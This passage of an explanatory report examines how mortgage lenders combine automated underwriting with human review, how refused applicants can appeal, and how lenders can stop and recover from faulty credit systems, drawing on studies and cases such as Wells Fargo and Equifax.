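*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) found that the pandemic reversed the ranking. It used data on millions of American car loans to compare applicants whom lenders' cut-off rules had sent to software with those sent to a person. After the pandemic began, the loans approved by software performed much worse than those approved by people, particularly among high-risk borrowers. Lenders that used only software also faced higher default risk than lenders that used both software and people.

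Khoei's explanation is that the models had learned from data collected before the pandemic, while underwriters could adapt. We can't conclude from one shock that underwriters would also adapt well to a housing crash, which might mislead them as much as the models. But the result does mean that testing human review in a calm year may underestimate its value, and a lender that removed its underwriters after such a test might need them later.

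### Is review a safeguard, a source of bias or a way to move blame?

Supporters of human review argue that people have information the AI lacks and can handle unusual files, and that nobody should lose a chance at a home without a person considering their case.

The best evidence that officers' private information helps comes from the Chinese lender, but its officers speak to every applicant before they decide. At American mortgage lenders, the loan officer often helps the applicant with her documents and a different department makes the decision. What the loan officer learned about the designer's new clients then helps only if it reaches the underwriter. Separating the jobs may also limit favouritism, since an underwriter who never meets applicants is less likely to help someone from her hometown.

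The evidence on unusual files looks contradictory. Khoei found that people coped better with unfamiliar conditions, but Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that they were worse at complex cases. Both findings may be right, because a complex case isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Software should be better at combining 40 familiar numbers, while a person should be better at noticing that one is wrong or that something important is missing. The designer's application involves both tasks. An underwriter should check whether her profit is really $86,000, but once the figure is right, the model may well weigh it better than the underwriter can.

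Human review can also be defended on the grounds of dignity, which none of these studies measured. A lower default rate can't settle that argument, because someone who believes that an applicant deserves a person's attention could accept a few more errors in return. The lender should then find out how many more, and check that the applicant gets that attention, since a reviewer who clicks "accept" without opening the file doesn't provide it or improve the decision.

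Critics reply that people bring their own biases. The Joint Research Centre's participants did, as did the Chinese loan officers who shared a hometown with the borrower. In American mortgages, the 2-point gap for Black applicants is smaller than the roughly 8-point gap an influential study found in the early 1990s, but it still disadvantages them if any of it reflects unequal treatment.

Reviewers may also be unable to see the software's bias. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang took real mortgage applications, changed only the applicant's race or credit score, and gave them to large language models. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. An underwriter sees only one version of each file, and the refusal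 may look reasonable. To find this bias, the lender has to compare many files or test the model itself rather than rely on individual overrides.

A cynical view is that lenders keep people in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Dreyfuss and Hoong name legal liability as a strong reason for keeping them. A lender that sells a defective loan to Fannie Mae remains liable even if Desktop Underwriter recommended approval, and a decision a person can explain is easier to defend in court. Fear of blame would also help explain why mortgage lenders mostly override the AI to refuse loans rather than approve them, and why LendingClub's reviewers raised interest rates.

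But none of the studies directly tested whether fear of blame affects underwriters' decisions. A lender could test this by promising a random half of its underwriters that nobody would question them for reasonably approving a loan that later defaulted. If that half approved more of the applicants the software recommended than the other half did, fear had been affecting their decisions. Even then, a lender could keep underwriters for legal reasons and still benefit from the errors they catch.

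### When overriding helps

The most important condition is that the reviewer has information the AI doesn't. The Chinese officers talked with borrowers, and their results were better when they used what they learned. The American specialists had only facts that the AI had already used, and they made its decisions worse. A mortgage lender should therefore give underwriters the original documents and a way to contact the applicant. If it can't, it should expect most overrides to do harm, unless its AI is much less accurate than the one Dreyfuss and Hoong tested.

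Reviewers also need a specific reason to disagree, as Lu's evaluators had when they responded to contradictions. A useful rule is that an underwriter who disagrees with the AI should be able to name the fact it missed or got wrong. This is stricter than asking for a written reason, which could be as general as the "more than ten years of experience" that one of the Chinese loan officers gave for trusting his own judgement over the model's.

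Good information won't help much if staff are tired, behind on their targets or afraid of blame. The Chinese lender reduced some of these problems by rewarding loan quality, but this couldn't fix fatigue. A lender also has to repeat its measurements when the market or the software changes.

The invented lender could act on this without hiring anyone. Its ten underwriters have 4,200 minutes a day for 500 applications. If they spent three minutes on each of 400 routine files, they would have 30 minutes for each of the other 100, which is as long as the Chinese officers' meetings. Those 100 could be applications from self-employed people, files with contradictory documents and cases unlike those in the model's training data. The routine files would get less scrutiny, and the AI would have made errors on some of them. The lender could estimate how many by following LendingClub's example and adding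 a few randomly chosen routine files to the 100 that get a full review.

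## Can a refused applicant challenge the decision and get it changed?

By the end of the month, the invented lender has refused 2,930 applicants. Suppose 147 of them appeal, meaning they ask a person to reconsider the decision, and 44 win. The lender can truthfully report that 30% of appeals succeed, or that appeals changed 1.5% of its refusals. Neither figure measures how well appeals correct mistakes, because neither accounts for how many refusals were mistaken.

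### What share of wrongful refusals do appeals correct?

A wrongful refusal is a final refusal that a careful review under the lender's own policy would reverse. Appeal reach is the share of all wrongful refusals that appeals correct. To calculate it, the lender has to audit refusals that nobody contested. Suppose an audit finds that 8% of the 2,783 applicants who didn't appeal should have had their loans, or about 223 people. Then

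$$\text{appeal reach} = \frac{\text{wrongful refusals corrected on appeal}}{\text{all wrongful refusals}} = \frac{44}{44+223} \approx 16\%.$$

About five in six wrongly refused applicants got nothing from a process in which 30% of appeals succeed.

The lender would probably audit a sample of uncontested refusals. If it re-examined 200 and found that 16 were wrongful, the 95% confidence interval for the wrongful share would be about 5% to 13%. Appeal reach could then be from 11% to 24%.

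The calculation also treats all 103 failed appeals as correct refusals. If 20 of those applicants should have won, reach falls to 15%. Some applicants who won may not have been wrongly refused. For example, if an applicant pays off a car loan after her refusal and then wins, the first decision may have been right. If this is true of 12 of the 44 successful applicants, reach is about 13%. The lender should therefore record whether each successful appeal corrected an error or reflected a change in the applicant's circumstances.

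There seems to be no public figure for appeal reach at any mortgage lender. The best public data on appeals come from business loans and cover only the refusals that borrowers contested.

### Six steps that can each fail

An appeal succeeds only if the applicant gets through several steps, and an assessor can measure each one separately.

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Learning that software played a part | Share of refused applicants who know this when asked a week later |
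| Receiving usable reasons | Share who can identify the fact or figure behind the refusal |
| Finding the route | Share who can find and start the right appeal without help |
| Supplying new facts | Share of appeals in which the applicant's evidence reaches the file and the reviewer opens it |
| Reaching someone with power | Share decided by a person who didn't make the first decision and can approve the loan |
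| Getting an answer in time | Share of successful appeals decided before the applicant loses the house |

Because the losses at each step multiply, most people can drop out even if no single step works very badly. If each of the six steps worked for 90% of the people who reached it, 53% would get through all of them. At 74% per step, only 16% would, which is the invented lender's appeal reach.

People who are told about the software may still not understand what it did. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online trial run for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, using invented applications for consumer credit. After judging five of these applications, only 46% of participants in the comparison group chose the correct description of the algorithm, which was that it flagged high-risk applicants for a person to review.

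Telling applicants in a refusal letter that they can appeal doesn't ensure that they will. Massachusetts lenders must tell every small business they refuse that it can appeal to a state review board. According to the Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Small Business Loan Review Boards Annual Report* (2025), the board reviewed two applications in the year to June 2025. The Division had counted six the year before. Some firms may have seen no point in appealing, since the board can't make a bank lend.

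The state also has a board for refused mortgages, but it checks whether the lender refused because of the property's location. The governing regulation, the Massachusetts Division of Banks' *209 CMR* (2017), generally excludes refusals for low income or high debt from the board's review unless the lender applied its standards unevenly. The board would be of little use to the self-employed designer if software had misread her tax return. An assessor should count an applicant as having found the route only if it could correct the mistake in her file.

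Many appeals seem to succeed because the applicant provides new facts. Professor Russel Griggs was the independent reviewer of a British appeals scheme for small-business loans from its start in 2011. Griggs (2016) wrote in *SME remedies*, a letter to the competition authority, that he had often seen refusals overturned because the small firm hadn't submitted correct information at first. These appeals would fail at a lender that allows only a tick-box request for review, with nowhere to attach a document.

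Speed matters more for a home-purchase loan than for most other loans. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5936504*, a British borrower complained that her broker had told her about a refusal too late for her to apply to another lender. The ombudsman's investigator recommended £150 in compensation. The Massachusetts mortgage board decides most cases within 45 days, according to the state Division of Banks' *File an appeal with the Mortgage Review Board*. If the seller gives the designer 30 days to arrange a loan, she could win her appeal on day 45, after she has already lost the house.

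### Three underwriters and the same answer

Whether an appeal reaches someone with the power to change the decision needs the closest inspection, because a lender can supply several reviewers who all lack that power. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4278648* describes how Santander refused a couple a mortgage after finding an undisclosed default at a former address. Their broker appealed with more evidence, and a different underwriter refused again. The broker then sent an explanation and court documents, but a third underwriter concluded that the refusal would stand until the company that had recorded the default removed it.

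The couple were able to appeal, supplied new facts and reached two new reviewers. But the third underwriter treated the credit record as decisive whatever the documents showed. That may be a sensible policy, since an underwriter can't easily settle a dispute over someone else's debt. It still gave the company holding the record more control over the outcome than the person hearing the appeal. An assessor should ask reviewers what evidence would make them reverse each common type of refusal, and test the answers with sample files.

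The ombudsman rejected the complaint. He found that Santander had applied its own criteria fairly and didn't have to give detailed reasons, because those reasons rested on commercially sensitive information. Other ombudsmen are also reluctant to replace a lender's judgement with their own. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman generally can't review a legitimate commercial decision to refuse a customer (*CS23 000529*).

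Some complaints succeed. The Equity Release Council's *Financial Ombudsman Service complaints data analysis Q1 2024* (2024) lists upheld complaints about loans that let older homeowners borrow against their homes, including one about a refusal because of a nearby commercial property. In another case, HSBC refused a couple a £250,000 mortgage because the husband would have been over 65 at the end of the term. According to MPA's *FOS slams HSBC for over-40s snub*, the ombudsman found that the bank had relied on untested assumptions about age and ordered it to pay £500 for distress and inconvenience, which compensated the couple without giving them the loan.

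Complaint totals are even harder to interpret. *Overview of Complaints 2025*, from Ireland's financial ombudsman (FSPO), counts 746 mortgage complaints, but the category includes disputes over interest rates on existing loans, so it isn't a count of contested refusals. Complaints that weren't about tracker mortgages (loans tied to a central bank's rate) took an average of seven months to close. The ombudsman can issue legally binding decisions, but few home sellers would wait that long for a buyer's complaint to be resolved. Its decisions are therefore better evidence of whether a lender treated people fairly than of whether an applicant can still get the mortgage she needs.

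### Are the reasons true, specific and useful?

The Irish Department of Finance's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review’s Market Commentary Report* summarises the experience of Credit Review, a public service for businesses and farms refused bank loans. Credit Review found that banks' reasons for refusing loans could be too generic to be much use, and that automation had cut borrowers off from advisers who used to help them fill gaps in their applications.

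The reason given in a refusal notice is true if it matches what the model did. To test this, an assessor can take a sample of notices, change the factor each one names, and rerun the application. The risk estimate should move in the expected direction, but it needn't drop far enough for approval, because an applicant may fail on both debt and property value, and correcting one would leave the other. If the estimate barely moves when the named factor changes a lot, the notice probably gives the wrong reason.

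To test whether a reason is specific, the assessor can give the notice and the applicant's documents to someone who hasn't seen the case and ask which entry caused the refusal. A reader told only "Insufficient income" would have to search the entire tax return, but one told "We used an annual profit of $68,000 from your 2025 return" can find that line and check the number.

A useful reason for refusal gives the applicant something she can do before the purchase falls through. She may be able to correct a figure, pay off a credit card or add a co-borrower within a week, but she can't build up three more years of trading history. The assessor could ask refused applicants what they would do next, then have an underwriter judge whether it would help.

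The British trial shows that more explanation isn't always better. Belton and colleagues randomly gave 8,860 adults one of four kinds of explanation and paid them for correct answers. The participants judged five credit decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant didn't have. In another, it used only a single fact and left out a £180,000 income. In the third, it left out a £280,000 income and other relevant facts.

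| | All available data | Main factors | Factors with data and sources | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted the false record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted the ignored facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

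People shown the decision rule were more confident than those who saw only the data, but they missed more of the algorithm's bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule makes sense. The extra material may also have hidden the problem.

The percentages are surely higher than a mortgage lender should expect, because participants were told that the algorithm could make mistakes, saw the applicant's true details beside the explanation, and didn't have to write an appeal. Every group also received an explanation, so the trial can't show how much explanations help overall. The differences between the columns are more informative. They suggest that a lender should show applicants the data it held, including facts the model didn't use, and shouldn't choose a notice based on how well informed readers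 feel.

### The smallest change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an application that would have altered the result. If $x$ is the application, $x'$ is a changed version, and $d(x,x')$ measures how different they are, the explanation is the solution to

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{such that the system recommends approving } x'.$$

Suppose the designer really earned $86,000 but the software read $68,000, the reverse of the mistake in the earlier example. The lender uses the small scoring formula and refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 5%. Her debts, including the new mortgage, would cost $2,267 a month, which is 40% of the misread income. With that ratio and one missed payment, her estimated risk is 5.2%.

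She would pass if her monthly payments were about $65 lower, if her profit were $70,000, or if she had no missed payment. Someone at the lender has to choose how $d$ compares dollars with missed payments, and that choice determines which change is "smallest". A change that is small by this measure may also be impossible, since she can't undo a payment she missed last year.

The larger danger is that the explanation is based on the applicant's file even when the file is wrong. Advice to cut her payments by $65 a month would be accurate for the figures the model was given, but she might pay off a small loan and reapply without ever learning that the software had left out $18,000 of her income. With the correct profit, her debt payments are 31.6% of her income and her estimated risk is 3.8%, so she qualified all along. A lender that gives counterfactuals should print the figures it used beside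 them and ask the applicant to check those first.

Changing one item can also affect others, and a counterfactual that holds everything else fixed can miss these effects. A bigger deposit lowers the loan but uses up savings that the lender may want the applicant to keep. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5520961*, two applicants alleged that their broker had increased the loan amount without their knowledge, which led the lender to score the application again and refuse it.

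A counterfactual from the model makes no sense for the 140 applicants whom staff refused against the system's advice, because the model had already recommended approval. For the others, changes that lead the model to recommend approval don't guarantee a loan if an underwriter still has to agree. The assessor should therefore take a sample of counterfactuals, make the suggested changes to the files, put them through the whole process, and count how many are approved.

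### Challenging the value of the house

Sometimes the disputed figure is the property's value. In the earlier example, a low valuation of the designer's house raised her loan-to-value ratio from 80% to 85.7%. To get back to 80%, she must either find another $16,000 or get the valuation changed.

CFPB's *Mortgage borrowers can challenge inaccurate appraisals through the reconsideration of value process* explains that American borrowers can ask for a "reconsideration of value". *How to request a Reconsideration of Value (ROV)* (2025), from Chase, a large American bank, gives errors in the report or doubts about its credibility as grounds for a request. These processes cover appraisals carried out by a person. An automated model will return the same value every time unless somebody corrects its data or uses another method, so simply rerunning it isn't a review.

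A British case shows why the lender should track the loan as well as the valuation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5421043*, NatWest refused an application after the first valuation. The applicant supplied more information, which the valuer reviewed. On 31 October 2024 an updated report confirmed that the property was suitable for lending, though at a lower value than she had hoped for, and NatWest made a mortgage offer on 8 November. In other cases, a valuer might raise the valuation by $5,000 and the lender might still refuse the loan.

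A lender should report how many low valuations applicants challenge, how many of those valuations change and by how much, and how many of the changes alter the lending decision. Published success rates for these challenges are hard to find. The number of low valuations that applicants challenge may be the most revealing figure, because the borrower in the 42BR story was tempted to accept a valuation that looked at least £25,000 too low.

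### High and low reversal rates

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the reversal rate in the British small-business scheme. In its first year, 39.5% of 2,177 appeals succeeded, and the Forum of Private Business concluded that banks were misjudging some risks, Image Reports wrote. When the rate had fallen to 20.8% partway through a later year, City A.M. took this as a sign of better decisions in *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*. The rate was back up to 28.7% in the year to March 2017, according to MPA, but that doesn't necessarily mean banks had become worse at lending.

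A high rate of overturned refusals may mean that first decisions are careless, but it may also mean that reviewers are open-minded, that applicants bring better evidence the second time, or that only people with very strong cases appeal. A low rate could result from excellent first decisions or from reviewers who uphold whatever their colleagues decided.

Suppose three lenders each make the same 267 wrongful refusals:

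| | Appeals | Successful | Reversal rate | Appeal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to appeal | 20 | 16 | 80% | 6% |
| The invented lender | 147 | 44 | 30% | 16% |
| Easy to appeal | 1,500 | 200 | 13% | 75% |

The lender with the lowest reversal rate corrects by far the most mistakes. A manager could raise its reversal rate by making the appeal form longer.

How often reviewers side with applicants also depends on the standard they apply. Ireland's Credit Review had upheld 597 of 1,014 concluded appeals (59%) by the end of 2024, while the Massachusetts small-business board found none of the eight refusals it reviewed over two years unreasonable. Credit Review considers whether the business is viable, whereas the board considers whether the refusal was unreasonable, and a bank can reasonably refuse a viable business. Credit Review's 597 also include cases in which the bank only promised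 to reassess the loan later if the business met certain targets. Borrowers must exhaust the bank's internal appeals before going to Credit Review, according to the record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), so those who reach it are unlikely to be typical of everyone a bank refuses.

Equal reversal rates can hide unequal reach. Suppose the invented lender's figures divide between two groups as follows:

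| | Wrongful refusals | Appeals | Successful | Reversal rate | Appeal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 150 | 120 | 36 | 30% | 24% |
| Group 2 | 117 | 27 | 8 | 30% | 7% |

Reviewers were equally receptive to both groups, but far fewer people in Group 2 appealed. They might have less time, read the lender's language less well, expect to lose, or have no broker. A broker argued for Santander's applicants, and also for a couple in a case described by CIFO. Skipton, a lender in the Channel Islands, had refused the couple largely because of the wife's dual nationality. Both challenges failed, but an applicant without a broker may never make one. The lender can see the gap between the groups only if its audit covers enough uncontested refusals from each.

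### Should lenders wait for an appeal?

A lender can automatically re-examine refusals without waiting for an appeal, often before sending the notice. Lenders call this a second look. MPA reports that Griggs credited much of the fall in successful appeals to "refer" processes, which British banks had introduced to reconsider business loans before refusing them. His explanation is plausible, because applicants have no reason to appeal if the bank has already corrected the refusal. But banks had also begun talking to customers more before deciding, so we can't tell from the figures how much the second look achieved by itself.

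Automatic review requires nothing from the applicant, so it covers people who don't know they can appeal. It can also correct a mistake while the purchase is still possible. It should narrow the gap between Groups 1 and 2, provided the lender doesn't select files in a way that favours one of them.

The main weakness of a second review is that the second reviewer usually has the same file as the first. If both rely on a summary that misstates the applicant's profit, they will probably agree. An applicant who appeals can say that the profit is wrong and send the page that proves it. She can also argue her own case, which she can't do in a review she never hears about.

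Spending half an hour on each of the 2,930 refusals would take 1,465 hours, more than the 1,400 hours a month that the invented lender's ten underwriters work between them. Suppose the lender instead re-examines the 600 refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those just below the cut-off or with contradictory documents. If these include 150 of the 267 wrongful refusals and reviewers catch 60% of them, they will correct 90, about twice as many as appeals do. That takes 300 hours, or 200 minutes per correction. Appeals, at half an hour each, take 100 minutes per correction, because a refusal is more likely to be wrong if the applicant appeals it than if the lender selects it for review. Reviewers may also approve some of the other 450 applicants by mistake, so the lender has to count wrongful approvals as well.

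The two methods work better together. During the second look, staff could send the applicant the few figures that mattered most and ask whether they are right. This would draw on her knowledge without making her start an appeal. The lender could also add 50 randomly chosen refusals each month to the 600. These would take 25 hours a month, and after four months the lender would have the 200 audited files it needs for a rough estimate of its appeal reach.

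## Can the lender stop the system, and how is that tested?

Suppose the invented lender re-examines 50 randomly chosen refusals and finds four self-employed applicants whose profit the software misread in the same way. The lender can easily correct those four decisions, but the software will keep misreading tax returns until somebody stops it, or at least the part that reads returns.

A stop button is weak evidence that the lender can stop the system. An assessor also needs to know how long faults go unnoticed, how quickly staff then stop the system, and whether the lender can keep making decisions while it is off.

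### Five kinds of stop

The EU's AI Act will require that people can halt a high-risk system, but it doesn't set out how much of the system to halt. At a mortgage lender, a stop can be as small as putting one file on hold or as large as recalling a month of decisions. The invented lender could share out the authority like this:

| Stop | Who may order it | Typical trigger | Applications in progress |
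|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one application | Any underwriter | A document contradicts the software's figure | That file waits for a person and the rest continue |
| Suspend one rule or product | The head of underwriting, or a duty manager outside office hours | Several files show the same error | Staff decide the affected type of file by hand |
| Return to an earlier model version | The manager responsible for the model | Results worsen after an update | Undecided files go through the earlier version |
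| Switch the whole system off | Any one of several named senior managers | A serious fault of unknown extent | No automated decisions go out, and staff take urgent files first |
| Recall past decisions | The heads of credit risk and compliance | Evidence that a fault changed earlier results | Staff hold unsent letters and unpaid loans, then contact applicants who already have a decision |

A stop that is too broad also does harm. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag possibly fraudulent deposits. Employees reviewed these deposits, and if the bank believed one was fraudulent, it typically froze all the customer's accounts. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, and the bank is compensating more than a million of them. The bank later began holding only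 the suspect deposit when that was enough. A mortgage lender faces a similar choice when one figure in a file looks wrong.

Returning to an earlier version of the system fixes a fault only if the new version introduced it. If an outside supplier provides wrong figures, both versions will use them. The earlier version may also have faults that the update corrected, and it may not reflect the lender's current credit policy.

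Recalling decisions works best before the lender has sent letters or paid out money. The lender can still make an offer to someone it wrongly refused, though that person may have lost the house by then. It generally can't take back a loan it has paid out just because its own software overestimated the borrower's income.

It makes sense to let one person order a stop but require two people to approve the restart. Restarting by mistake brings the fault back, which is worse than the delay the invented lender would face from a mistaken one-hour stop.

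### When another company runs the software

A lender that relies on Desktop Underwriter can stop submitting files, but only Fannie Mae can repair a faulty rule or restore an earlier version. While the lender isn't using the system, it can sell Fannie Mae only loans that meet the conditions for manual underwriting.

Fannie Mae can also switch off a function that lenders would rather keep. Fannie Mae's *Applications & Technology* announced four hours of maintenance on the company's appraisal-checking tool, starting at 9 p.m. on Friday 21 March 2025. During that time, Desktop Underwriter couldn't offer appraisal waivers, which let a loan go ahead without an appraisal. Lenders didn't choose the timing, though few would have minded at that hour.

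NIST's *Manage*, part of an online guide to its voluntary risk framework, recommends that organisations verify their contingency plans for critical AI systems run by other companies. An assessor can apply this by asking the lender for the contract clause on notice of model changes, the supplier's emergency contact details, and a record of when somebody last used those details. If the contract gives the lender no say over when an update arrives, the lender doesn't control whether it can stop the system by returning to an earlier version.

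### How many decisions does a fault reach?

Five quantities describe how well a stop works:

- **Detection time** runs from the start of a fault to its discovery.
- **Halt time** runs from the discovery to the last affected decision.
- **Affected decisions** are the decisions the lender made while the fault was running.
- **Fallback capacity** is the number of applications the lender can decide each day with the system off.
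- **Time to put right** runs from the discovery until the last wrongly treated applicant has a corrected decision or compensation.

Halt time ends when faulty decisions stop reaching applicants. If refusal letters go out in a batch at 5 p.m. and nobody empties the queue, that can be hours after someone stops the software.

Suppose a fault at the invented lender runs for six working days before anyone finds it, and staff halt it half a day later. At 500 decisions a day,

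$$\text{affected decisions} = 500 \times (6 + 0.5) = 3{,}250.$$

Finding the fault a day earlier would have spared 500 applicants, compared with only 125 if the lender had halved the time it took to stop the system, so this lender should spend its money on detecting faults sooner.

All 3,250 files need checking, though most of the decisions may be right. If the fault was that the system misread tax returns, and a tenth of applicants are self-employed, it could have changed about 325 decisions. If it raised the refusal rate for self-employed applicants from 40% to 70%, it caused about 98 wrongful refusals. An assessor should ask for all three numbers, because a lender can make the same incident look large or small by reporting only one.

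### What a ten-day stop costs

With the system off, the ten underwriters have to decide every file by hand. If that takes 17.5 minutes a file, their 4,200 minutes a day give a fallback capacity of 240 files. In a ten-day stop,

$$\text{backlog} = (500 - 240) \times 10 = 2{,}600 \text{ files}.$$

If the lender can decide 100 more files a day than it receives after the restart, clearing the backlog takes 2,600 ÷ 100 = 26 working days. A two-week stop therefore disrupts the lender for more than seven weeks in total.

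Unless the lender pays for overtime, the 100 extra decisions bring the same underwriters' workload to 600 files a day, and their time per file falls from 8.4 minutes to seven. They therefore check the software less carefully during the weeks when a bad repair would show up.

Each applicant's wait depends on the order in which staff take the files. If the lender decides new applications on the day they arrive and uses only its 100 spare decisions a day on the backlog, the last of the 2,600 applicants wait 26 working days after the restart. The self-employed designer, who has 30 days to arrange her loan, could lose the house. If staff take every file in order of arrival, nobody waits much more than five working days. The backlog still takes 26 working days to clear, but many more people share the delay. Staff could also put applicants with an early purchase deadline first.

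These costs give a manager good reason to leave a faulty system running. Suppose the tax-return fault causes 15 wrongful refusals a day and takes ten days to repair. As before, each wrongful refusal costs the lender $6,000 in lost profit and the applicant $24,000. Suppose also that during a full stop, 200 creditworthy applicants give up waiting and borrow elsewhere, which costs each of them an extra $2,000.

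| | Cost to the lender | Cost to applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | $900,000 | $3.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Switch it off for ten days | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

The lender saves $300,000 by doing nothing, and its applicants lose $3.2 million more. The manager also sees the 200 lost customers in the month's figures, but not most of the wrongly refused applicants, because they never appeal.

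A narrower stop removes most of this conflict. If staff decide only the 50 self-employed files a day by hand, this takes 875 minutes and leaves 7.4 minutes for each of the other 450, so no backlog builds up. A manager is far more likely to accept losing one minute on each of those 450 files than a queue of 2,600. But a narrow stop is safe only if the fault is confined to the self-employed files, and lenders can be wrong about that.

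### Wells Fargo noticed the error and carried on

When borrowers can't keep up their payments, a bank may offer a loan modification, which changes the terms so they can stay in their homes. From at least 2011 to April 2018, errors in Wells Fargo's formulas overstated legal fees in the calculation that decided who qualified. As a result, the bank failed to offer modifications to some borrowers who should have received them.

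According to the CFPB, the bank learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that the problem hadn't stopped anyone from getting a modification. The bank tried to correct the fee calculation anyway. In March 2018, it discovered that the correction hadn't worked and that the bank was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. According to the order, the incorrect outcomes included wrongful foreclosures, and compensation came to about $77.2 million for about 3,200 accounts, or roughly $24,000 each.

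The bank first reported that it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification to 625 customers, with about 400 foreclosures, and believed it had corrected the problem in October 2015, according to National Mortgage News. After the bank extended its review to April 2018, the totals rose to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). The CFPB's 3,200 accounts aren't directly comparable, since they include every incorrect outcome from the error, but they suggest that the error had wider effects than even the bank's second count showed.

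A stop button would have made little difference here, because the bank didn't believe the system needed stopping. The bank needed a better test of the 2013 conclusion. Staff could have recalculated the results for a few hundred refused borrowers, using the real fees instead of the estimates. Repeating this after the attempted repair would probably have shown that the estimates were still too high.

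The CFPB describes a smaller error that also lasted years, from July 2013 to September 2018. Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead, so it never considered them for a type of loan modification that needs no application. That is about three people a month, far too few to show in any overall rate. According to Inman (2021), the OCC found in 2021 that the bank's decision tools had contributed to errors that harmed borrowers, and that the bank had failed to "detect, prevent, and quantify" mistakes in time.

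These tools served existing borrowers in difficulty rather than new applicants, and the orders describe formula errors rather than machine learning. The lesson about stopping a system still applies, and such an error would be harder to find in a learned model because nobody could read the formula.

### Equifax took 17 days to halt a fault it was already investigating

On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models then calculated the age of events such as late payments using a fixed date instead of the current one. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement in which Equifax denied wrongdoing, records that the company opened an investigation on 22 March, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. Equifax (2022) had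 told the public that the fault was fixed on 6 April.

The CFPB (2025) found that Equifax had put test code into a live system. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least ten points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax had said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The 139,000 and 300,000 figures can both be right, because the second may include scores that went up.

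| | Equifax's scores | Wells Fargo's modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Fault began | 17 March 2022 | 2011 or earlier |
| Company noticed | By 22 March 2022 | Late 2013 |
| Fault ended | 8 April 2022 | April 2018 |
| Detection time | 5 days | About 3 years |
| Halt time | 17 days | About 4½ years |
| Reach | Over 600,000 people with scores at least 10 points too low | About 3,200 accounts with incorrect outcomes |

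In both cases, the fault ran longer after the company noticed something than it had before. The comparison is a little harsh on Equifax, since a company can open an investigation before it knows the cause. But a company that sees unexpected scores can warn its customers or withdraw the scores while it investigates.

Lenders could not stop using the scores in time because they learned of the fault too late. Equifax's chief executive told investors in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so those talks began well after the repair. By 27 May, a source had told the trade press that the fault might have affected about 12% of scores, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

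Correcting the decisions took far longer than fixing the code. Equifax offered to repay lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' interest rates or premiums, and "dozens" of them did so, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Lenders could claim for customers in Pennsylvania until the end of 2024. This remedy helps borrowers who paid too much but does little for applicants who were refused, because they have no loan rate to correct.

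A second coding error that March duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, Equifax found another 10,000 duplicates, some dating back to January 2020. A lender that reports only its halt time would leave out the cleanup time, which was about seven months in this case.

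### Outages as unplanned tests

An unplanned outage shows what the lender can do without the system. Early on 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, began reporting errors at one of its American sites. Most of the affected services were recovering by about 6 a.m. Eastern Time, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

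Mortgage software took longer to recover. Users had trouble logging in to Encompass, a widely used loan-processing platform, during an incident that lasted about eight hours, according to *Special Messages is experiencing issues* (2025) on IsDown, a website that collects suppliers' status notices. Blend, which makes software for mortgage applications, had an incident of about 12 hours (IsDown, *Major Amazon Web Services (AWS) Outage*, 2025), and an application portal from the supplier MeridianLink had one of about five hours (IsDown, *Mortgage Access impacted by AWS partial global outage*, 2025). The notices don't include the number of lenders or applicants affected.

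If the invented lender had kept all its documents on a platform that nobody could log in to, its fallback capacity that day would have been zero rather than 240. A day with no capacity leaves 500 files waiting, which take five working days to clear. An assessor should therefore check whether underwriters can reach the tax returns and credit reports when the main platform is down.

Having two underwriting systems may not help either. On 22 October 2025, errors in Encompass intermittently affected Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac's rival system and credit services for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Encompass Services and Partner Network is experiencing issues* (2025). A lender that reached both underwriting systems through Encompass couldn't have relied on switching from one to the other. Encompass also went down in 2024 after a faulty update from the security company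 CrowdStrike, but Fannie Mae told American Banker that it wasn't affected. Its underwriting system could have been running normally while some lenders couldn't reach it through their usual software. How many lenders share the same few suppliers is a question about dependence across the whole market.

Outages test only part of the lender's control. Everyone notices when a login page fails, so an outage shows the lender's fallback capacity but not how quickly staff would notice a system that runs normally while wrongly refusing applicants.

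### Alarms for changed data

NIST's *Measure*, from the same guide, recommends setting acceptable limits for a system's performance, monitoring data from outside, and recording how long it takes to respond to faults and to repair them. It leaves each organisation to set the limits.

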